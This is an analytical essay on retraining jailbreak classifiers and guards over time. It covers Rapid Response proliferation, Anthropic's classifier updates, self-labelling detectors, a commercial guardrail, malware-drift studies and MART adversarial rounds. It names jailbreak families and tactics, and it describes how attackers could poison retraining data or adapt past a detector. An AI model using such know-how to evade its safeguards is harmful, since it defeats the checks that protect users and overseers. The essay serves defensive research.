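Progress is less reliable still when a developer trains on only the newest attacks. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, and an attacker who can shift each feature by a limited amount. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the first class's average to −0.2 and the second's to +0.2. A classifier retrained on those attacks reverses the weight, and the attacker then shifts the feature the other way. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough features like this the classifier never converges, even though a stable solution exists that ignores those features. The proof assumes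 that the developer discards earlier attacks, so it supports cumulative training.

Results are more hopeful for a learner that fits all past attacks exactly. They depend on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner. The opponent shows the learner one input at a time and can declare each guess wrong as long as at least one classifier of the permitted type fits all the answers so far.

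Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, use it to bound the total number of successful attacks on a defender that can update after each one. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the current model and changes methods at any time. If the defender stops updating, the guarantee covers only attackers that don't adapt. This favours continued updating, although Montasser and colleagues say their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

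The number of rounds can depend heavily on which errors the attacker reports. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 phrases is forbidden, and that a filter must block exactly one phrase. A wrong filter makes two errors: it blocks a harmless phrase and allows the forbidden one. A hostile attacker can report only the first error each time, so finding the forbidden phrase may take 999 rounds. If the attacker instead reports one of the two errors at random, each round has a 50% chance of revealing the forbidden phrase. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to any finite set of possible classifiers. In each round, the learner picks a classifier that fits every past counterexample, chosen so that the next counterexample has at least a 50% chance of lowering the Littlestone dimension of the remaining candidates. The expected number of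 rounds is therefore proportional to the dimension.

The floor therefore comes from the imperfect fit to past attacks, not from the repetition itself. In the 200-input example, a learner that never repeats a known mistake would eventually fix input 1. But any pattern of labels is possible there, so the Littlestone dimension is 200, and the learner might have to see a large part of the population one input at a time.

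The guarantee also doesn't cover most red-teamers. Braverman and colleagues assume that the choice of counterexample would stay the same if the model and the right answers swapped places. Redwood's contractors looked only for injuries the classifier missed, not for harmless sentences it blocked, so a swap would have changed their choices. The learner must also know how the attacker picks counterexamples, but a developer facing inventive people doesn't know this. For a large neural network, the Littlestone dimension is probably so high that the bound exceeds any number of rounds a developer could run.

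## Blocking a jailbreak tactic after seeing a few examples

The case for frequent retraining depends on how many examples a model needs before a tactic stops working. Training on about 5,000 tool-assisted snippets had only a weak effect on Redwood's classifier, and the illustration with five tactics assumed that 100 or 400 examples of a tactic would be enough. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured this for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They updated a defence using one successful attack from each of six families, then tested it on new attacks from the same families. With the best update method, those attacks succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and altered versions of them less than 1/15 as often.

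The defence trained on more than a single attack, because a language model first turned each one into about 1,000 variants. But the defender had to catch only one real attack per family.

The researchers suggest that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind soon after it appears, rather than try to build a model that resists every jailbreak. They point out that attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release.

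### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues defended OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller open language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each was protected by an input guard, a classifier that blocks a request or passes it on to the model. The guard was Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as Redwood's classifier. To succeed, an attack had to get past the guard and draw an answer from the model that another language model judged harmful.

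The six families were PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Some are programs that keep revising a request until it works, while others rely on fixed instructions or on encoded text. The researchers ran each family on three sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set provided examples for the defender, the second tested the same tactic, and the third tested an altered version, such as one with a different encoding. The sets didn't overlap, so a guard couldn't pass by memorising requests. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, so the researchers left out that combination.

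An update had three steps:

1. The defender received one successful attack from each family. In other runs it received more, for example 5 or 25.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarised the strategy behind an example and then wrote a similar attack for a different harmful request. It made about 1,000 attempts per family.
3. The defender updated its defence using the examples, the variants and a set of ordinary requests.

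Peng and colleagues call the second step "jailbreak proliferation". Sinha and colleagues tried a similar method, direct imitation, on inference problems, but it needed about 1,000 human attacks before it helped. Their generator had to learn to imitate from those attacks, whereas Llama 3.1 could imitate an attack when instructed to.

Some of the variants were flawed. In one example from the paper, the language model was supposed to write a request for help making a bomb but instead wrote one about how to build a warning signal for a community emergency. Training on that as an attack teaches the guard to flag the form of the request, because its content is harmless. This may be enough to stop a tactic, just as badly labelled imitations still helped in the earlier study, but it could also make the guard block harmless requests that take a similar form.

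The researchers compared five ways of updating the defence.

| Method | What the update does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the guard | Trains the guard on attacks, variants and ordinary requests | Best on both the same tactics and altered versions |
| Text patterns | Adds search patterns, written by a language model, that block any matching request | Over 15-fold reduction on the same tactics, but much weaker on altered versions |
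| Embedding classifier | Fits a simple classifier to numerical summaries of the requests | Also much weaker on altered versions |
| Examples in the guard's prompt | Shows the guard the five most similar known attacks with each request | Lost less on altered versions than the two methods above |
| Defensive suffix | Appends a reminder, written by a language model, to the user's request | Sometimes better on altered versions than on the originals |

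Text patterns did well on the first test because a program that generates jailbreaks tends to reuse its wording. They did worse on altered versions, probably because a change of wording can prevent a match.

### Results after one example per family

Fine-tuning the guard reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same tactics and 93.6% on altered versions of them. The update was based on only six observed attacks, or five for GPT-4o.

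An average over six tactics can hide one that still works, and the paper plots the results for each tactic without giving the numbers. After the update, 0.4% of the original success rate remained. If all six tactics worked equally well at the start, then even a single tactic responsible for all the remaining success would work only about 2.4% as often as before. So most or all of the six seem to be blocked, at least on this test. Altered versions kept 6.4% of their original success rate, so retraining weakened them as a group without blocking them all. By the same reasoning, five could have stopped working while one still worked about 38% as often as before.

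Attack success generally fell further as the defender saw more examples, both for the original tactics and for altered versions, though the altered versions usually still succeeded more often. With fine-tuning, more examples helped little against the original tactics because one example was already enough to block nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

With one example per family and no variants, the fine-tuned guard still let 12% of attacks succeed, averaged over the same tactics and the altered versions. With 1,000 attempts at variants per family, this fell to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the amount of training the same by repeating examples when there were fewer variants, so the improvement came from seeing a tactic in many versions and not just from longer training. Attack success was about 40% lower when the strongest language model wrote the variants than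 when the weakest did, although it didn't fall steadily across the models in between. More variants also roughly halved attack success against the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but they hardly helped the defensive suffix.

These results make very small batches look more practical. In the illustration with five tactics, the rarest made up 4% of attacks, and blocking it took 2,500 examples against a fixed target. If a single real example is enough, the defender would expect to see one after about 25 attacks. Machine-written variants could make up for how few examples of each tactic a small batch contains.

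It's less clear that they would have solved it for Redwood. Each family in this experiment is a program with a recognisable style, while "imply the injury" covers a very wide range of stories. Most of the machine-written paraphrases that got past Redwood's classifier no longer included the injury. A larger classifier would probably have learned faster too. The experiment shows that one example can be enough for a guard of this size to block a narrow tactic, but a broad tactic could require far more.

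### Refusals of ordinary requests

Peng and colleagues also measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT with inappropriate ones filtered out. After fine-tuning, they adjusted the guard's threshold until the system refused ordinary requests in the training data as often as before. On WildChat, refusals rose slightly, and less than with the other four methods.

They suspect that this result is partly specific to WildChat, because Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on those requests and fine-tuning taught it what they look like. That could also have helped against attacks. Once the guard rates WildChat requests as very likely harmless, the defender can use a stricter threshold without refusing more of them, which catches more of everything else, including attacks.

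Some of the fall in attack success may therefore have come from learning about ordinary requests rather than jailbreaks. But this can't explain most of the variants' benefit, because the guard trained without variants also trained on ordinary requests, and it let through about nine times as many attacks.

WildChat is also a fairly easy test of over-blocking. The requests most likely to be wrongly blocked are harmless ones that share a tactic's form, such as asking for help with a cipher puzzle, and a general collection may contain few of them. Refusals could rise more for a defender whose users send such requests more often.

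### The attackers didn't get another turn

Peng and colleagues generated the test attacks by running the six families on new harmful requests. They don't describe letting an attacker search again after the guard was updated. The result for the same tactics therefore covers new uses of a known tactic but not adaptive attacks.

This matters most for the families that revise a request based on how the target responds. Such a program keeps revising until a request works, so its successes are tuned to the system it attacked. If that system used the old guard, some of those requests would probably fail against any other guard, as in Redwood's tests across classifiers. If the same program were run against the new guard, it might find a different wording that gets through.

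The altered versions were meant to simulate attackers who adapt, and they show that the guard learned more than the exact form of the examples. But the researchers chose the alterations themselves, one set for each family, whereas an attacker could try many and keep whichever worked. Even at a 1.3% success rate, repeated attempts could eventually succeed if they are independent, but if the guard recognises the tactic itself, a hundred more uses of it may all fail.

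Jain, Hartmann and Li write in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks have this limitation because they use attacks collected before the evaluation. In their tests on AI agents, an automated attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time on its first turn, before it had seen how the defender responded. Nasr and colleagues exposed the same gap in published defences with adaptive attacks.

Peng and colleagues concede that attackers who know about the method might design jailbreaks to exploit it, and call for more research on this. Their code is public, so someone could rerun the attack programs against the updated guard, but nobody seems to have published results from doing so.

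The experiment does support the claim that one example can stop people who use a jailbreak much as they found it. That would be valuable, because a jailbreak posted online can reach many people who couldn't have invented or altered it. It provides less evidence about the people who invent jailbreaks. To judge frequent retraining, we still need to measure how long a skilled attacker takes to get a known tactic working again after each update. If it takes ten minutes, retraining every day won't achieve much against that attacker.

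The experiment also tested only single updates. It compared defences given different numbers of examples, but it didn't include attackers responding to the first update and so providing new examples for a second. We therefore don't know whether attackers would have switched to new tactics, or how much refusals would have risen after twenty updates.

### Anthropic's retest on human attacks

Anthropic, which employed some of the paper's authors, adopted the method within months. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against people using the model to make biological weapons. The company's classifiers check both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the research as an important reason to believe the company can fix jailbreaks promptly.

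Anthropic also tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of these classifiers. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company split the prompts into an earlier and a later half, generated variants from the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

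This is the closest thing to a replication, although it came from the same company. It's more realistic than the original experiment in one important way, because people wrote the attacks and may have changed tactics over time. But the later attackers never faced the retrained classifier, so, as in the original experiment, their attacks couldn't adapt to it. They may also have been the same people who wrote the earlier attacks, reusing their tactics. The result is good evidence that the method works on attacks written by people, but much weaker evidence about how those people would have responded to the update.

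The downside of retraining was also easier to see here. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so the classifier wrongly blocked about a fifth more of them. These questions are harmless but close to the subject the classifier is supposed to guard, which makes them a harder test than WildChat. Anthropic thinks that training on more harmless examples of advanced biology would probably reduce the problem. If it didn't, and each update raised the rate by a similar amount, frequent retraining would soon make the classifier block too many questions for the model to be useful to biologists.

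### How long a fix takes

The same report gives times for each part of the process.

| Stage or type of response | Time |
|---|---|
| Creating a new classifier | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Evaluating it | 1 to 2 hours |
| Putting it into use | Days in some cases |
| Fixing a weakness by adjusting the classifiers | Often 1 to 10 days |
| Developing a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |

Retraining is the fast part of the process and takes much less time than the daily rounds that Wallace and colleagues ran. A developer following Anthropic's procedure could train and evaluate several classifiers in a day, but probably couldn't deploy all of them.

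These times start when the company learns of a jailbreak, so an attacker who keeps one private has longer to use it. To find jailbreaks, Anthropic runs a programme that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal ones, meaning those that work on most questions in a dangerous subject. It also wants people to use the programme to report jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic uses slower, more powerful classifiers to detect successful attacks after the conversation, and outside firms monitor forums and black markets.

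Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast depends on both how often people find such jailbreaks and how quickly the company fixes them. If each one stayed usable for five days, the forecast would allow a new one every 25 to 50 days. A public challenge on earlier classifiers gave some reason to expect long gaps between jailbreaks. Of the 339 people who got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours each on average.

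If finding a jailbreak took fifty hours and training against it took a few, the ratio would favor the defender. But the attacker may not have to start over after the update, because modifying a known jailbreak could take far less time than finding it did.

A delay of several days is more acceptable for some kinds of misuse than for others. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm or an attacker needs the model's help over a long period. Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix after a few days could interrupt the project. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough. Redwood originally aimed to prevent even a single failure, which is impossible with a method that responds only after an attack has succeeded.

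### The Fable 5 fix in June 2026

In 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The company then trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Before it was ready, the company used a stopgap that sent certain risky prompts to a less advanced model, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the government's order, but that period included negotiations and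 tests by CAISI, so it doesn't show how long the technical work took.

The 99% figure is close to the result for known tactics in the 2024 experiment, but it applies only to the specific technique in the report. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of that technique and doesn't say whether it used machine-written variants. The fix also made the classifier flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Peng and colleagues kept refusals almost constant on a research dataset, but in this case and in the biology test, stopping more attacks also led to more legitimate work being blocked.

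Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive abilities that weaker models also had, but it plans to monitor its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it intends to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms their severity, so users don't have to wait for a finished classifier.

### Jailbreaks that retraining may not fix

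Training on more examples may do little against jailbreaks that exploit the limits of a classifier's input. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looks harmful alone. The company's earlier system checked the two separately. Even after training on many such answers, a classifier that checks answers alone would have to either let the attacks through or block harmless text that looks the same.

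Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. In tests with human red-teamers, this reduced successful attacks by more than half. It also used 50% more computing, until Anthropic redesigned the system to run the more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious conversations. Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language classifier had also needed to see the conversation.

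Red-teamers later spent more than 1,700 hours on the redesigned system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result for the system as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much retraining contributed.

A developer may not know at first which kind of jailbreak it faces. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity allows for this, since reviewers can raise a rating if the weakness would take a long time to patch. A sensible procedure would be to retrain first, because retraining takes only hours, and then check whether new uses of the tactic still succeed.

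Automatic retraining also gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that attackers can slip misleading examples into the variants a classifier trains on, causing it to block harmless requests or miss real jailbreaks. People could check the variants before training, but reading about 6,000 of them would take much longer than the 30 to 40 minutes needed to create the classifier. Checking a sample, or using another model to check them all, would be faster but less reliable.

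Other researchers have also automated the discovery of attacks. The guard in *DARWIN* (2026) trains continually on jailbreaks from a program that keeps developing new ones, and it caught an average of 95.0% of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks. The guard can train on a tactic before anyone reports it, but only if the program finds that tactic before attackers do.

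## Retraining a jailbreak detector as attacks change over time

Peng and colleagues tested single updates on attacks they had generated themselves. Developers also need to know how a defence holds up over months, as people share new jailbreaks and drop old ones. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) replayed ten months of jailbreaks and ordinary requests in date order and retrained a detector as often as once a week. The detector they trained only once missed 4.2% of later jailbreaks, while the one they retrained weekly missed 0.3%. Both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. After the first month, the retrained detector learned from its own decisions instead of human labels.

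### Ten months of dated examples

The data cover late February to late December 2023 and include about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. Each jailbreak is a human-written template that fits in a single message and works with many different harmful requests.

The requests treated as harmless come from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues used to measure refusals, and keep their original dates. The researchers had a language model answer every request. They then read the 1,200 requests whose answers a moderation tool flagged and found that 54 were jailbreaks.

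About 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated posts from sites such as Reddit and Discord. The researchers relabelled the posts, mostly by hand, because many marked as jailbreaks were role-play stories that couldn't be used to make any other request.

The other 3,000 are partly simulated. On the website JailbreakChat, people posted jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. The Internet Archive had saved the site 188 times during the period, and from these copies Piet and colleagues recovered 76 jailbreaks and their changing vote counts. They treated the day a jailbreak received the most votes as the day it appeared, and ignored its earlier votes. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random. About half the draws imitated novices by favouring jailbreaks in proportion to their total votes, and the rest imitated experienced users by favouring them in proportion to how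 fast their votes were rising. Each jailbreak template got its own harmful request, so the detector couldn't do well by memorising requests.

The researchers also removed 18 forum posts that matched a JailbreakChat template but were dated before its peak. The templates therefore appear in roughly their real order, although a template may have circulated for weeks before its peak. The researchers used votes to guess how often people used each template.

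The 3,000 draws use only 74 templates, about 40 times each. Most of the test therefore measures whether the detector catches new uses of templates it has already seen, which is much easier than catching an adaptive attack.

### How a detector ages

The detector is a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that the researchers fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from harmless requests before a chatbot answers them. They trained it on the first month of data with human labels. To compare detectors fairly, they fixed the false positive rate and measured how many jailbreaks got through.

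At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the false negative rate of the detector trained once rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

| Period and detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| All later months, trained once | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| All later months, retrained weekly with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| All later months, retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
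| Last month, trained once | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Last month, retrained weekly with its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Last month, retrained monthly with its own labels | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If jailbreaks were spread evenly over the period, 4.2% corresponds to roughly 150 missed jailbreaks and 0.3% to roughly 10. The researchers repeated the main comparison ten times with different random seeds, and the results for the detector trained once varied by about two percentage points either way. The gap at a 0.1% false positive rate is clearly larger than this variation, but the gap at 1% is about the same size. The last-month figures are much less precise because they come from single runs and a 0.1% false positive rate over one month corresponds to only about two harmless requests.

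The detector trained only once still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks in the last month. Most new templates must have resembled old ones closely enough for it to recognise them. This slow pace of change also made self-labelling possible.

### Learning from its own labels

Self-labelling works like this:

1. People label the first month of requests, and the researchers train the detector on them.
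2. The detector classifies every request that arrives in the following week.
3. The researchers add those requests to the training set and treat the detector's decisions as correct labels.
4. They retrain on everything collected so far.
5. The retrained detector classifies the next week's requests, and the process repeats.

It saves almost all the labelling. In the version with human labels, people would have had to check about 540 requests every week. A real service receives far more, and Piet and colleagues consider labelling them all infeasible. The results of the two versions were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other.

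*MORPH* (2024), a study of malware detection, explains that self-training, in which a detector trains on its own labels, can follow gradual change if the model updates at intermediate steps. In a hypothetical example, jailbreaks move one unit away from their old wording each week, and a detector recognises anything within three units of a jailbreak it has trained on. If it retrains weekly, new jailbreaks are always one unit away, and it labels them correctly. If it retrains every four weeks, it labels the first three weeks' jailbreaks correctly but labels the fourth week's as harmless, then trains on that mistake. With human labels, it would still miss the fourth week's jailbreaks when they arrived, but retraining would correct the error.

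The retraining interval should therefore matter more with self-labels than with human labels, and it did. The researchers compared three intervals for a detector whose first training set covered only one week. The table shows the share of jailbreaks the detector missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| Source of new labels | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
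| The detector itself | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| None (never retrained) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With human labels, about five updates over ten months did nearly as well as about forty. Redwood wanted frequent updates mainly to push attackers towards new tactics, which this experiment couldn't test because the attackers' choices were already fixed. It tested only the other benefit of updating, keeping up with changes that happen anyway. In 2023 those changes seem to have been slow enough for an update every month or two to be enough.

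Updating the detector every two months on its own labels did not improve it. Monthly self-labelling worked well in the final month for the detector that started with a full month of human labels, so the detector needed either more frequent updates or more human labels at the start.

### When the detector teaches itself mistakes

*ADAPT* (2025), another malware study, describes "self-poisoning", in which wrong labels reinforce themselves as the data change. A jailbreak that the detector misses enters the training set labeled as harmless, which makes the next version more likely to miss similar ones. Training on all past data normally protects earlier fixes, but here it also preserves the wrong labels.

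Several results from Piet and colleagues show that retraining a detector on its own labels can easily make it worse than not retraining it at all. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector that started from one week of data missed 2.5% of jailbreaks with weekly self-labelling and 2.0% with no retraining. To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the requests the detector was least sure about. This raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, again slightly worse than never retraining. Uncertain requests are the most useful ones for a person to label, but the detector's own labels for them are the most likely to be wrong.

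Smaller or less thoroughly trained detectors had the same trouble. TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, missed 6.5% of jailbreaks without retraining, 5.4% with self-labels and 0.3% with human labels. When the researchers froze the 3-billion-parameter model and trained only a small classifier on top of it, self-labelling raised the miss rate from 3.6% without retraining to 4.4%, while human labels cut it to 0.1%. The main result, that self-labels are as good as human ones, depends on having a capable detector, a month of good labels and gradual change.

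An attacker could also exploit retraining by finding one jailbreak that gets through and sending hundreds of variations, each of which becomes a training example labelled "harmless". The attacker doesn't need access to the training system, because the service collects the examples itself. Someone who wanted to disrupt the service could send harmless requests that the detector mistakes for jailbreaks, so that it learns to block more of them. Piet and colleagues didn't test either attack, since they assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it.

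### Finding attacks the detector has never recognised

Self-labelling can't teach the detector about a kind of jailbreak that it always misses. For such cases, Piet and colleagues propose a separate system, active monitoring, which looks at what a request does instead of how it is worded:

1. The chatbot answers the request, and a moderation tool checks the answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
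2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak template from the harmful request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the template as a jailbreak.

The variety of harms matters because a model sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one again. That produces ten harmful answers of the same kind, even though the template may not be reusable.

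On the 2023 data, active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector. It missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It did much better than the retrained detector on jailbreaks from two automated attack programs, GCG and AutoDAN, which weren't in the data. It caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks that produced harmful answers, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

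These results show how badly the detector would have labelled its own training data if automated attacks had suddenly become popular. 86% of successful GCG attacks would have entered the training set labelled as harmless, so more frequent retraining might well have made the detector worse.

Active monitoring can start only after a harmful answer, so it cannot stop the first use of a new jailbreak. The researchers also think it raises too many false alarms for the detector to be retrained automatically on what it flags. They suggest using it to flag possible new jailbreaks for human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the training set.

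Later researchers have looked for warning signs in incoming requests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes an alarm for when a classifier's inputs no longer resemble its training data, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes one for when the mix of attacks has changed enough to need a response. A developer could use such an alarm to decide when to retrain, rather than retraining on a fixed schedule. The guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) already updates when requests look unusual. In the paper's own tests, it reached its best performance after a median of two update steps, though some attacks required up to 38.

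### A live detector with human confirmation

A detector that flags unusual requests can miss harmful ones that look ordinary. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on false claims about territory. It flagged none of them as unusual, and its F1 score was only 19 out of 100. They were comparing it with their own system, which the security company Sangfor uses to update a commercial guardrail.

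In Sangfor's system, a person confirms each new weakness and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless variations and check the labels. The system retrains the guardrail on the data from all rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The company previously needed 40 to 90 hours.

Ming and colleagues describe six rounds between April and June 2026, three on jailbreak tactics and three on harmful subjects that the guardrail hadn't covered. The table shows F1 scores on real customer requests for the three tactics.

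| Tactic | Before round 1 | Just before its own round | After its own round | After round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese (round 1) | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Role-play (round 5) | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols (round 6) | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each tactic needed its own round of retraining. Training on five other weaknesses raised the detector's score on the mathematical symbols tactic by only 11 points, and training on that tactic added another 28. Later rounds barely affected earlier gains, as we'd hope with cumulative training.

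The original guardrail's errors also suggest that self-labelling would have failed here. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, so the other 57% would have become "harmless" training examples. It also wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests, which would have become "harmful" examples. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly because it makes the process hard to poison.

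This is the company's own account of its product. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new weaknesses without engineers taking over. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. Real people sent these requests and could have reacted to each update, but the scores come from fixed test sets, so they don't show whether anyone got around the new versions.

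### What malware researchers found earlier

Malware researchers have studied ageing detectors for longer, and malware detectors age much faster. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that the F1 score of a detector trained on one year of Android apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Over about seven years, a detector without updates missed an average of 38% of malicious apps. With monthly updates and analysts labelling 200 apps each month, the best existing method missed 14% and the paper's new method missed 9%.

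Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, trained two other Android detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next four. Their F1 scores averaged 0.50 and 0.49 without retraining, and 0.79 and 0.82 with monthly retraining on every new app, correctly labelled. The performance of detectors for Windows programs and PDF files declined much less, though the PDF test lasted only ten weeks. The right retraining interval therefore depends on how quickly a particular kind of attack changes, and a schedule that was good for jailbreaks in 2023 may be too slow now. These results compare monthly retraining with none, so they don't show whether weekly retraining would have helped more.

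Malware research also gives reason to be careful with self-labelling. DroidEvolver was an Android malware detector that updated itself on its own labels. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-examined it in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, without the biases in the original evaluation, and its performance quickly collapsed as it trained on its own wrong labels. They still considered self-labelling promising if developers use only high-quality labels. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the damage from wrong labels by waiting before adding new samples to the stored examples that the detector is repeatedly trained on.

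A cheaper option is to have people label a small selection of the new data. Kan and colleagues saw gains from retraining on as few as 1% of each month's apps, chosen because the detector was unsure about them. The jailbreak study only tests having people label everything or label nothing after the first month, so it doesn't show how well this would work for jailbreaks. The smaller detectors did so badly with their own labels that a few hundred human labels a month might be worth paying for.

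### Attackers who can't respond

Piet and colleagues tested every detector on the same sequence of weekly jailbreaks, regardless of what it had already blocked. If a template stopped working in June, the simulated users kept sending it in July, and the detector got credit for catching it each time, although real users would probably have dropped it.

A change in which templates attackers use can greatly change the miss rate, even if the detector is no worse. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks arrive in a week, 990 using old templates and ten using new ones. A detector that catches all the old ones and seven of the new ones misses 0.3%. If everyone then switches to new templates and the detector still catches 70% of them, it misses 30%. With self-labelling, the 300 missed jailbreaks would also enter the next training set marked as harmless requests.

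The detector trained once might also do worse against real attackers, since they would have good reason to repeat whatever got past it. So we can't tell whether the advantage of weekly retraining would grow or shrink. The recorded jailbreaks reflect some adaptation, because their writers were responding to companies that kept training chatbots to resist them. But the writers weren't responding to this detector, and one that improved every week might have made jailbreaks change faster than they did in 2023.

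In malware detection, keeping up with change and resisting deliberate evasion have turned out to be largely separate problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that no earlier strategy improved both over a three-year test. Adversarial training alone held an evasion program's average success rate to 0.6%. Also updating the detector on newly labelled samples helped it keep up with ordinary changes in software, but raised the evasion program's success rate to 19.4%. The paper's method, which continues adversarial training alongside the updates, kept both benefits.

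## Automated attackers facing a model updated between rounds

Redwood expected attackers to look for new tactics once retraining had made the old ones useless. The attackers in the study by Piet and colleagues couldn't adapt, because the researchers replayed attacks from 2023. A program that trains against each new version of the target model can find new tactics. Experiments with such programs mostly support Redwood's expectation, since their attacks stay more varied when the target keeps changing. But none of these experiments seems to have measured how often the target needs to change.

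### Four rounds of MART

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, started with two copies of LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, and trained one to attack the other. To get the process going, people wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts, of which the researchers kept roughly 700 for testing. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker reads a prompt that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
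2. The target answers them. Two reward models, trained to predict human ratings, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that got unsafe answers.
4. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
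|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| A test set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the first test set, unsafe answers fell by 84.7% as measured by a reward model. That figure is probably too high, because the same reward model had selected the target's training data. When people judged the answers, the unsafe share fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a drop of a little over half. The reward model flagged many more answers than people did before training and fewer than they did afterwards, so it exaggerated the improvement.

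The attacker's prompts worked slightly more often in round 2 than in round 1, although the target had become safer on both test sets, but the attacker later fell behind. The researchers stopped at about 10% because the attacks no longer produced enough useful training data, and they suspected that further progress would need people or other attack programs. At Redwood, dmz had worried that the rounds would stop producing useful data once one particular attacker could no longer win, even if others still could.

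MART also differs from Redwood's loop in what the target learns from. In the middle rounds, the target gave one answer to each prompt. If the answer was unsafe, the prompt went into the attacker's training set instead of the target's, so the target trained on attacks it had already resisted. In the first and last rounds, a successful attack could also enter the target's training data, paired with a safer answer. To get safer answers, the researchers put a safety instruction in front of the prompt in the first round and took several answers per prompt in the last. The target improved in every round, including the middle ones, which is another reason to keep failed attacks.

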